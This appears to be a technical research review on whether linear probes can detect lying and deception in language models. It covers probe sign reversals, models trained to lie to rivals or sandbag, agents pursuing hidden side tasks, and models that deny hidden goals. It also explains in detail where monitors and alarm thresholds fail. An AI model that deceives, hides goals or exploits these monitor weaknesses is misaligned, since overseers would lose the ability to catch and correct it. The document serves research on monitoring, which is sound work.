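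The rate of lying does not predict which probes reverse either. But no ally-fitted probe had a final-layer AUROC above 0.056 among the recorded models that told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time. In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the final-layer AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals more than 90% of the time, then fell to nearly zero within a few checkpoints. A developer who tested the probe halfway through training would have seen no sign that it was going to reverse.

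Jayabahu compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models, each with one version trained to lie and one instructed to lie. All sixteen models played the game perfectly, and the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on every one. An earlier result on Llama-3.1-8B had seemed to show that training hides the truth in a way that instruction does not, because the probe scored 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 when the model had only been told to deceive. But the instructed Llama model was also worse at the game, lying on only 73.5% of rival trials.

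### Middle layers and inferred bits

In the reversed cases that Jayabahu plots by layer, the ally-fitted probe also reached 1.000 at an earlier layer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, but linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually still indicated the correct answer. Their best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

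Reading the middle layers might therefore avoid the reversal without any examples of lies, but it is hard to know which layer to use. In reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-fitted probe worked perfectly only in layers 10 to 13 of 32 and scored 0.000 by layer 18. In Gemma-2-9B, it still worked at layer 16 of 42 and began to fail around layer 24. Accuracy on ally trials doesn't show which layers are safe, because a probe can be perfect on those trials and still reverse on rivals.

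The game is also much easier than lie detection in practice. The answer is a single token and the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe might just read the bit copied from the prompt. Jayabahu tested this by having models work out the bit. For example, one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and the bit is 1 if the first queue holds fewer. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is good evidence that the probe was not copying a word from the prompt.

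The ally-fitted probe reversed less strongly in this version, with AUROCs of 0.374 to 0.551 across the sampled layers in Gemma and a low of 0.285 in Qwen2.5-14B. Both models lied to rivals only some of the time, and three attempts to train a model on the task using rewards failed. The nearly complete reversal has therefore appeared only where the bit is written in the prompt.

A probe may also read a bit that the model doesn't use. Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the activations of instructed Gemma-2-9B at layer 32 and measured how often the model answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. Varying the strength and sign of the ally-fitted direction moved this share between 16% and 93%, while the mixed direction moved it only between 37% and 52%. The ally-fitted direction was worse at reading the truth but had more influence on the model's answers. This fits the idea that it partly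 tracks the answer, although other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

### A new probe or a frozen one

Perfect aliasing also makes it harder to compare prompts or training runs. If a researcher trains a new probe for each condition, a change in AUROC may come from a difference in the probe rather than in the model.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen versions of an instruction about rivals, ranging from a hint to consider whether revealing the bit was wise to a demand to lie every time. When Jayabahu fitted a separate probe on ally trials for each version, the AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When Jayabahu instead trained one probe on a reference version, froze it and applied it to the other fourteen, the AUROCs ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. This suggests that the very low scores came from fitting a new probe for each version, rather than from some wordings reversing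 the model's representation of truth.

The gap was largest for the strictest instruction. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both used the same model, prompts and activations, so the whole difference came from the direction each probe measured.

A new probe can be a better choice than a frozen one. When Jayabahu froze mixed probes trained on stated bits and applied them to bits that a model had to infer, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe before interpreting a difference as a change in the model.

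### Being told to lie and lying

Deception probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive prompts have a related ambiguity, because their labels, which record the prompt, can differ from labels for actual lying. Suppose the model lies on a share h of trials after the honest prompt and a share d after the deceptive one. With equal numbers of both, and counting only trials where the deceptive prompt calls for a lie, the two labels agree on a share

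½[(1 − h) + d].

In one of Jayabahu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time after the honest prompt and 68.8% after the deceptive one, so the label for lying matched the label for the instruction on 78.5% of trials. If a model always obeyed the prompt, the two labels would match on every trial, and no test on those trials could distinguish a probe for lying from a probe for the instruction. At 95% agreement, a researcher needs about 500 trials to find 25 on which the labels differ, and at 99% agreement, about 2,500.

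Where the labels did differ, the probe's sign depended on the wording of the prompts. Jayabahu trained probes on Gemma-2-9B using four of five wordings, then tested whether each probe could tell lies from truthful answers under the wording left out. Only two wordings produced enough of both kinds of answer. In the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other. Both the training and test wordings differed between these results, so it's unclear which difference mattered, but an operator who relied on either probe alone could have been badly wrong about the direction.

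### Negated statements

Truth probes had already failed in much the same way on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B using mostly affirmative statements, such as "The earth orbits the sun." The probes were right 81 to 83% of the time on scientific facts, but only 37 to 41% of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun," depending on the layer.

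The training labels fit "true" and "true and contains no negation" almost equally well. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit, including "true and commonly believed" and "believed by person X". They added 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%. This may be partly because the added statements made up only about 3% of the training set, so a probe could get nearly all of them wrong and still fit the data well. But *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that training on statements and their opposites improves generalization.

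Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions in the activations. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let q be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out the topic and other irrelevant features, the activation is

t·g + t·q·p,

where g is a general truth direction and p is a direction whose meaning depends on polarity, that is, on whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

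For affirmative statements this is t(g + p), so a probe trained on them can do well by measuring along g + p. For negated statements the activation is t(g − p), and the probe's score is

t(g + p)·(g − p) = t(|g|² − |p|²).

The probe ranks true negated statements above false ones if g is longer than p, and below them if p is longer. If g and p have the same length, their scores contain no information about truth. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe find g, because only g predicts the label in both. The same analysis applies to the game if q is +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, and p is the direction of the prescribed answer.

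Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured these quantities in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements was −0.415. If p and g are at right angles, this means p is about 1.6 times as long as g.

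The relative strength of g and p changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements about cities. The probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. By the middle layers they handled both kinds well. At layer 7, p explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and g about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%, and g dominated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal feature of how it represents truth.

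Early layers are therefore risky for negated statements, and late layers were risky in Jayabahu's game. Probes on middle layers do well in both studies of Llama, but Vicidomini's reversal occurred in a middle layer of a smaller model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that how well a probe generalizes across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. If so, a layer that is safe in one model may not be safe in another.

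### Why a second tail doesn't help a truth probe

An alarm that flags both very high and very low scores works when ordinary cases score near the middle and misbehavior pushes scores toward either end. But with a truth probe, ordinary cases score at both ends. In the game, honest answers score high when the bit is 1 and low when it is 0.

Suppose the scores of honest answers form two equal groups, centered on +3 and −3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A 1% false-positive rate then requires cutoffs at about ±5.33. Scores for lies to rivals have the same distribution, so the alarm catches 1% of them, no better than chance. This is true whether the probe follows the true bit or the prescribed answer, because reversing every score on rival trials only swaps the two groups.

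Probes that score whole statements have the same problem. Honest models write many false sentences, such as when they make up wrong options for a quiz or quote a myth before correcting it. If the probe learned only from affirmative statements and reverses on negated ones, it gives the lie "Paris is not in France" a high score, like the honest statement "Paris is in France", and the truth "Paris is not in Australia" a low score, like the wrong quiz options, so neither high scores nor low scores separate lies from honest text.

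To detect lies in the game, a monitor has to compare the probe's reading with the model's answer. It could keep the score when the model says 1 and flip its sign when the model says 0. In the example, honest answers to allies then have scores centered on +3. If the probe follows the true bit, lies have scores centered on −3, and flagging scores below 0.67 catches more than 99.9% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%.

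If the probe follows the prescribed answer and the model gives that answer, lies are centered on +3, the same as honest answers. The comparison turns a complete reversal of the truth score into no signal, so no threshold can separate the lies from the honest answers. Multiplying the probe's scores by −1 doesn't help, because it moves both groups together. An operator could reverse the score for rivals only, but would first need to know whom the model was treating as a rival.

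When a probe scores deception directly, honest replies can get intermediate scores regardless of what they assert. An alarm for unusually low scores can therefore still catch lies that lower the score instead of raising it.

### Training data in which the labels disagree

Perfect aliasing comes from the training data, so the remedy is to add examples on which the candidate labels differ. Rival trials do this in the game, and negated statements do it for polarity. According to Bürger's summary, *Truth is Universal* used both affirmative and negated statements to build a detector that recognized lies in 52 more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Bürger acknowledges in the comments that the general truth direction might be a combination of other features, in which case it could fail on new kinds of text.

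Jayabahu's mixed probe needs labeled examples of the model deceiving rivals, which an operator may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. Von Klinski and colleagues show how to separate some labels without such examples. They suspected that truth probes fail to distinguish truth from instruction-following, because honest answers are usually true and also follow instructions. To test this, they ask a question such as "What is 7+6?", tell the model to answer in square brackets, and supply two replies themselves. The correct reply, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the incorrect one, "[11]", follows it.

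Most of the earlier probes tested ranked the incorrect answers above the correct ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one had AUROCs between 0.032 and 0.393. The exception scored 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on another, in which the system prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on affirmative statements, negated statements and questions that the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. They paired each question with both a right and a wrong answer and labeled the answers by the facts, so the false answer was the one that obeyed the prompt. This probe scored 1.000 on the test with brackets, while an earlier probe trained on similar data without these questions scored 0.105. The perfect score is expected because the training data targets the same confusion as the test. The new probe's AUROC of 0.976 on another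 set of answers is better evidence. In that set, the true and false answers both followed a prompt to play someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther.

This method works only for confusions that researchers think of and can build examples for. To separate "true" from "commonly believed", they need true statements that few people believe but that they can label with confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that researchers can never rule out every such alternative, because they can reliably label only statements whose truth is clear.

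A probe can also pass tests for known confusions and still have the wrong sign elsewhere. One probe reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up "Did you lie?" On Gemma 4 31B, it was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests, which covered instruction following, a character's beliefs and how likely the model was to give each answer. But when true and false answers both followed the prompt for a character with false beliefs, its AUROC was 0.171, where chance is 0.5.

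## Whether probes keep their direction on new kinds of deception

Operators usually train deception probes on lies that are easy to produce and hope the probes will also detect other kinds of deception. This worked for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Llama-3.3-70B, but when another researcher used the same datasets with smaller models, some of the probes ranked deceptive answers below honest ones.

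### Thirty transfers between datasets

That test, from August 2026, used three datasets: roleplaying dialogues, conversations about insider trading, and answers to test questions, some of them from a model that was sandbagging. For each of five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the researcher trained one linear probe per dataset and tested it on the other two, making 30 transfers in all. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model, on new examples from the dataset used for training, and 0.468 across the 30 transfers.

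Probes may have learned something that carries over even when their average AUROC is close to 0.5. For example, two transfers with AUROCs of 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.5, but both separate the two groups well once the sign of the first is flipped. In this test, all five probes trained on roleplaying reversed sign on the sandbagging answers.

| Model | AUROC on sandbagging | AUROC with the score reversed |
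|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 | 0.727 |

The standard errors were at most 0.016, so these reversals are not sampling noise. The five results average 0.21, and the other 25 transfers average 0.52. Reversing only these five probes would raise the overall mean to 0.565. Reversing all 30 would raise it to 0.532 but make most of them worse, since only 11 had an AUROC below 0.5.

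### Possible causes other than deception

The small models only read answers written by Llama-3.3-70B, and the labels record whether that larger model was being deceptive. The probes therefore measured how a small model represents another model's deception, which may differ from how it represents its own. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a test without this problem, in which researchers got open models to lie in 12 settings and then fine-tuned the same models to recognize their own lies. The AUROC was 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie and about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out of the training. Performance on the new kinds therefore stayed above chance on average, although these were fine-tuned classifiers, not probes.

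The formats also differed, since the roleplaying data consists of free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers in a fixed layout. Probes seem to transfer easily when only the topic changes. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, was perfect on lies about other subjects in all six combinations. However, all the lies came from one template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize that template.

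The questions themselves may be a bigger problem. In a follow-up with 912 of the sandbagging answers, all but 50 were either deceptive answers to weapons questions from WMDP or honest answers to academic questions from MMLU. The benchmark alone therefore predicted deception with an AUROC of 0.946. Probes trained on the sandbagging data reached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on new examples even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests they relied on an easy clue. A probe that happened to score weapons questions lower than academic ones would appear reversed on this data, whatever it detected about deception.

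The follow-up also showed that the sign can depend on which tokens a probe reads. For Llama-3.2-3B, the researcher trained one probe on activations averaged over the whole reply and another on the last four tokens, then used both to score the original answers and a version that replaced each answer with one fixed sentence stating the chosen option.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original answers | AUROC, fixed sentence |
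|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

Using the fixed sentence raised one AUROC and lowered the other. The replies in that version differ only in the chosen option, so any remaining signal must come from the question or the choice. In earlier trials, removing only the formatting tags from the answers made little difference.

For the same transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, Yoo and Skapars got an AUROC of 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the August test. They used layer 15 of 32, while the August test used about layer 9, and they rescaled every coordinate to have the same variance. Either difference might have reversed the direction of the scores. An operator with no labeled sandbagging answers could have chosen either setup and would not have known whether a higher score indicated more or less sandbagging.

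### Geometry and writing style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) investigated why probes fail on new data, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on the data they were built for, but the lowest AUROC on a transfer between datasets was 0.147.

Kumar considered four hypotheses about how the models represent deception: along a single direction, in a multidimensional subspace, in a cone formed by adding positive amounts of several directions, or only through entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next word. The results clearly ruled out the entropy hypothesis. Entropy's correlation with the probe's score was never stronger than 0.454, and removing the part of the score predictable from entropy lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

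The evidence against a single direction is less clear. Kumar reports that one dimension gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more recovered the signal. But that dimension was the main axis of variation in the data, which may not be the direction that best separates lies from honest answers. Kumar's linear probes, which each score along one direction, were nearly perfect on familiar data. The failed transfers are better evidence because they show that a direction that works for one kind of deception can fail for another.

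Reading the wrong layer does not seem to explain those failures. According to a published summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar moved each probe to the layer that worked best for the new dataset and retrained it there on the original data. The average AUROC fell slightly, by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 in the 27-billion-parameter one. So knowing the best layer for a new kind of deception would not have fixed these probes.

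Writing style had a large effect. The same summary reports that a probe trained on neutral text had a mean AUROC across eight styles, including pirate speech, poetry and sarcasm, of 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 in the 27-billion one. Like the mean of 0.468 in the August test, the 0.485 mean could hide some strong reversals.

Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The mean AUROC rose to 0.979 in the smaller model and 0.983 in the larger one, so training on varied styles can give a probe a direction that also works on styles outside its training data. But every style involved the same kind of deception, in which a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions falsely. The result therefore doesn't show that the direction would work for sandbagging.

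### Why a low alarm might still miss the deception

If an operator responded to these reversals by adding an alarm for low scores, an AUROC of 0.2 would not show that the alarm would ever go off. The AUROC compares the scores of deceptive and honest test answers, but the alarm compares each score with a cutoff set on calibration data, usually everyday chat. A test format that raises or lowers all the scores equally therefore changes the alarm rates without changing the AUROC.

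The following example uses invented numbers. Scores in everyday chat have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the operator raises an alarm when a score is above 2.58 or below −2.58. Scores for honest and deceptive test answers each have a standard deviation of 1, and deceptive answers score 1.2 lower on average than honest ones. The AUROC is therefore 0.20 in every row, and the rows differ only in the average score of the test answers.

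| Mean score, honest / deceptive | Low alarm, honest | Low alarm, deceptive | High alarm, honest | High alarm, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1.2 | 0.5% | 8% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| +2 / +0.8 | under 0.001% | 0.04% | 28% | 4% |
| −2 / −3.2 | 28% | 73% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

In the first row, honest test answers score like everyday chat, and the low alarm flags a few of the deceptive ones. In the second row, the low alarm almost never goes off, while the high alarm flags honest answers seven times as often as deceptive ones. In the third row, the low alarm flags most of the deceptive answers but also more than a quarter of the honest ones.

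Setting separate cutoffs using honest test answers would make the other two rows the same as the first. This requires no examples of deception, but the power is still only 8% because a shift of 1.2 is small. The operator also needs to know that the calibration answers are honest, which is hard to establish for a model suspected of sandbagging. If a tenth of them were deceptive, the low cutoff would move to about −3 and catch fewer than 4% of deceptive answers.

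### A much larger training set

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that probes can keep their direction. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of which end in a reply containing a falsehood that the model should recognize. Usually the transcript itself shows that the reply is false, for example because an earlier document contradicts it.

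About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately. The first reply and the answer to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive. In 39,250 transcripts the final answer is stock text, such as "Yes, I was being straight with you." The same text is true after an honest reply and false after a deceptive one, so a probe can't rely on the wording alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the honest and deceptive transcripts by length and number of messages. These steps remove several of the clues that could match the training labels and give a probe the wrong sign.

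They tested the probes on AI agents in two collections of simulated tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, a system prompt also told the agent to pursue a hidden task the user had not requested. The probes had to distinguish the steps after the agent began this hidden task from its earlier steps and from honest runs. For comparison, other language models rated how suspicious the agent's actions were, without seeing its reasoning.

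| Tasks | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The gap in power between the probe and the text monitor is much wider than these AUROCs suggest. On BashArena runs by Qwen3.5-397B, the probe caught 73% of the relevant steps at a false-positive rate of 1%, while Claude Haiku 5.5, the text monitor with the AUROC of 0.976, caught 35%. Under the normal-shift model, their AUROCs would correspond to catching 72% for the probe and 68% for Haiku.

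The probes had one advantage over the text monitors: they read activations from a model whose system prompt contained the hidden task, and the text monitors could not see that prompt. But a probe that only recognized this prompt would fail to separate the steps before the agent began the hidden task from the steps after. Its AUROC would be between 0.81 and 0.85, based on the step counts for the three largest agents on SHADE-Arena. The best probe must therefore have detected more than the prompt, though it may have benefited from hidden-task steps coming later in a run.

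A text monitor can also appear reversed because of how missing scores are handled. Claude Opus 5.5's safety filter blocked about half of the hidden-task steps from Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena, but only about 5% of the other steps. When the researchers counted blocked requests as no alarm, AUROC was at or below chance. Giving them the highest suspicion score corrected the ranking but left no usable threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, because blocked requests alone pushed false positives above that rate.

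### Thresholds carried over from training data

The SHADE-Arena and BashArena detection rates use thresholds set on ordinary steps from the same tasks. In two other tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on honest training transcripts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. This is closer to what an operator has to do when a new kind of deception appears in an unfamiliar setting.

One test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China sometimes answer falsely. For Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, two of the four types of probe detected 86 to 100% of the deceptive answers, with false-positive rates of at most 4%. On Kimi K3, a much larger model, the simplest type detected only 17% of them and flagged no honest answers, so its threshold was too strict. On the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, three types wrongly flagged most of the honest answers.

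In the other test, a hint led models to abandon an answer they would otherwise have chosen. On Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, which use fewer parameters per token than the other models tested, the two more complex types of probe flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers. Scores for ordinary answers can thus move far enough in either direction to make a threshold useless, as in the invented example.

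### The contrast score

Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the probe's scores on two opposite answers. After each of the agent's steps, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They record the probe's score with "No" supplied as the model's answer, then with "Yes". The contrast score is the "No" score minus the "Yes" score.

Suppose the context adds the same amount c to both scores. Let d be +1 if "No" is a lie and −1 if it is true, and let g be how strongly the probe responds to falsehood. The contrast is then

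(c + g·d) − (c − g·d) = 2g·d.

A contrast score can remove a shift in the baseline, because the offset c cancels, but it cannot correct a reversal, because g remains. With c = 5 and g = 1, an agent that has misbehaved gets 6 − 4 = 2, and an honest one gets 4 − 6 = −2. If the probe responds to this kind of deception in the wrong direction, so that g = −1, the misbehaving agent gets −2 and the honest one gets 2.

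Even the offset cancels completely only if it is the same for both answers, and the probe may score the words "Yes" and "No" differently. In an example from the test with hints in *Telling FIBS*, the contrast was −14.81 for an honest answer and −0.48 for a deceptive answer to the same question. The deceptive answer scored higher than all 197 honest answers from that model, but a threshold of zero would miss it, so the operator still has to calibrate the threshold.

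For the two simpler types of probe, the formula also converts each score to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function before subtracting. Scores of 1 and −1 then give a contrast of 0.46, but adding 5 to both scores reduces the contrast to 0.016. A large offset can therefore make a clear lie look marginal, though it doesn't change the sign of the contrast.

The added question may also help because it turns every new kind of misbehavior into a yes-or-no answer about the model's own conduct, a format the training data covers heavily. The probe then only has to detect whether a familiar kind of statement is false, without recognizing the misbehavior itself. If differences in format caused some of the reversals in the August test, the added question would help prevent them.

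The operator still has to choose the question. On BashArena, the general question produced too many false alarms on long runs, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task, which raised AUROC by up to 0.12 for one type of probe. An operator who doesn't know what the model might be hiding can't be that specific. A follow-up question also doesn't guarantee the right sign, since the "Did you lie?" probe in the previous section reversed when a character's false beliefs were involved.

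### Denials of hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no monitor could detect from the text alone. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probe had to distinguish these false denials from true denials of goals the model did not have. The table also shows a simpler method, self-report, which measures how much more likely the model is, when asked, to admit than to deny that its answer was untruthful.

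| Hidden behavior | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers business customers to one cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises the work of apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
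| Assumes that the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Answers math questions wrongly in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

All eight AUROCs are at least 0.5, which is good evidence that the probe's direction carried over to lies without visible contradictions. But the probe was not clearly better than self-report, and at a 2% false-positive rate it would miss more than half of the lies in most of these models.

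The math model was the main exception. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not believe it has a hidden goal when the conversation doesn't bring up the behavior. When they had each model show its hidden behavior earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC on the math model rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the conversation now also contained a wrong answer to a math problem. The probe may have responded partly to that error, which resembles the falsehoods in its training data.

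The cloud-provider model pursues its goal only when the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer. For other users, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials, and the researchers argue that the model may have no such goal in that context. A developer who tested it only with such users would probably find nothing wrong. The probes target statements the model believes are false, so they aren't designed to catch a model that misleads people with true statements or believes its own justification.

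### Choosing the sign without labels

Yoo and Skapars came closest to adapting a probe to new deception without labeled examples of it. They had a language model choose among the 100 main axes of variation in the roleplaying data, but the probe still learned its weights, and therefore its sign, from the roleplaying labels.

In another experiment, Yoo and Skapars found that a probe can fail on a new kind of deception even when it uses the right axes. They used labeled sandbagging answers to find the axes a sandbagging probe would rely on most, then trained a probe on the roleplaying data using only those axes. Its AUROC on sandbagging was below chance. A probe trained directly on sandbagging answers reached 0.869 with the same 100 axes, so the axes did contain useful information. The roleplaying probe probably failed because some of them distinguish honest from deceptive answers in both datasets,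 but in opposite directions.

An operator can't determine the sign from unlabeled traffic without a further assumption. If the scores form two clusters, the operator might assume that the smaller one is misbehavior because misbehavior is rare. That could work if the clusters are far apart, but a rare and harmless type of request would also form a small cluster. With a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, as in the invented example, the two groups would merge into one hump.

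Natarajan and colleagues suggest matching the probe to the kind of deception, which requires knowing the kind in advance. Training on many kinds avoids that choice, but adding more kinds may help little. When Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the training set at 39,000 transcripts, using 28 kinds instead of 14 changed the mean AUROC on SHADE-Arena by at most 0.005. Most kinds already include both honest and deceptive answers after honest earlier replies, and both after deceptive ones. This balance may do more than the number of kinds to determine the probe's sign.

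Nobody has yet shown that such training would have prevented the reversals in the August test. The training set for *Telling FIBS* includes 6,700 transcripts built around deliberately wrong answers to MMLU questions, so its probes were trained on examples of sandbagging. Their weakest result on hidden goals was still for the model that sandbagged on math.
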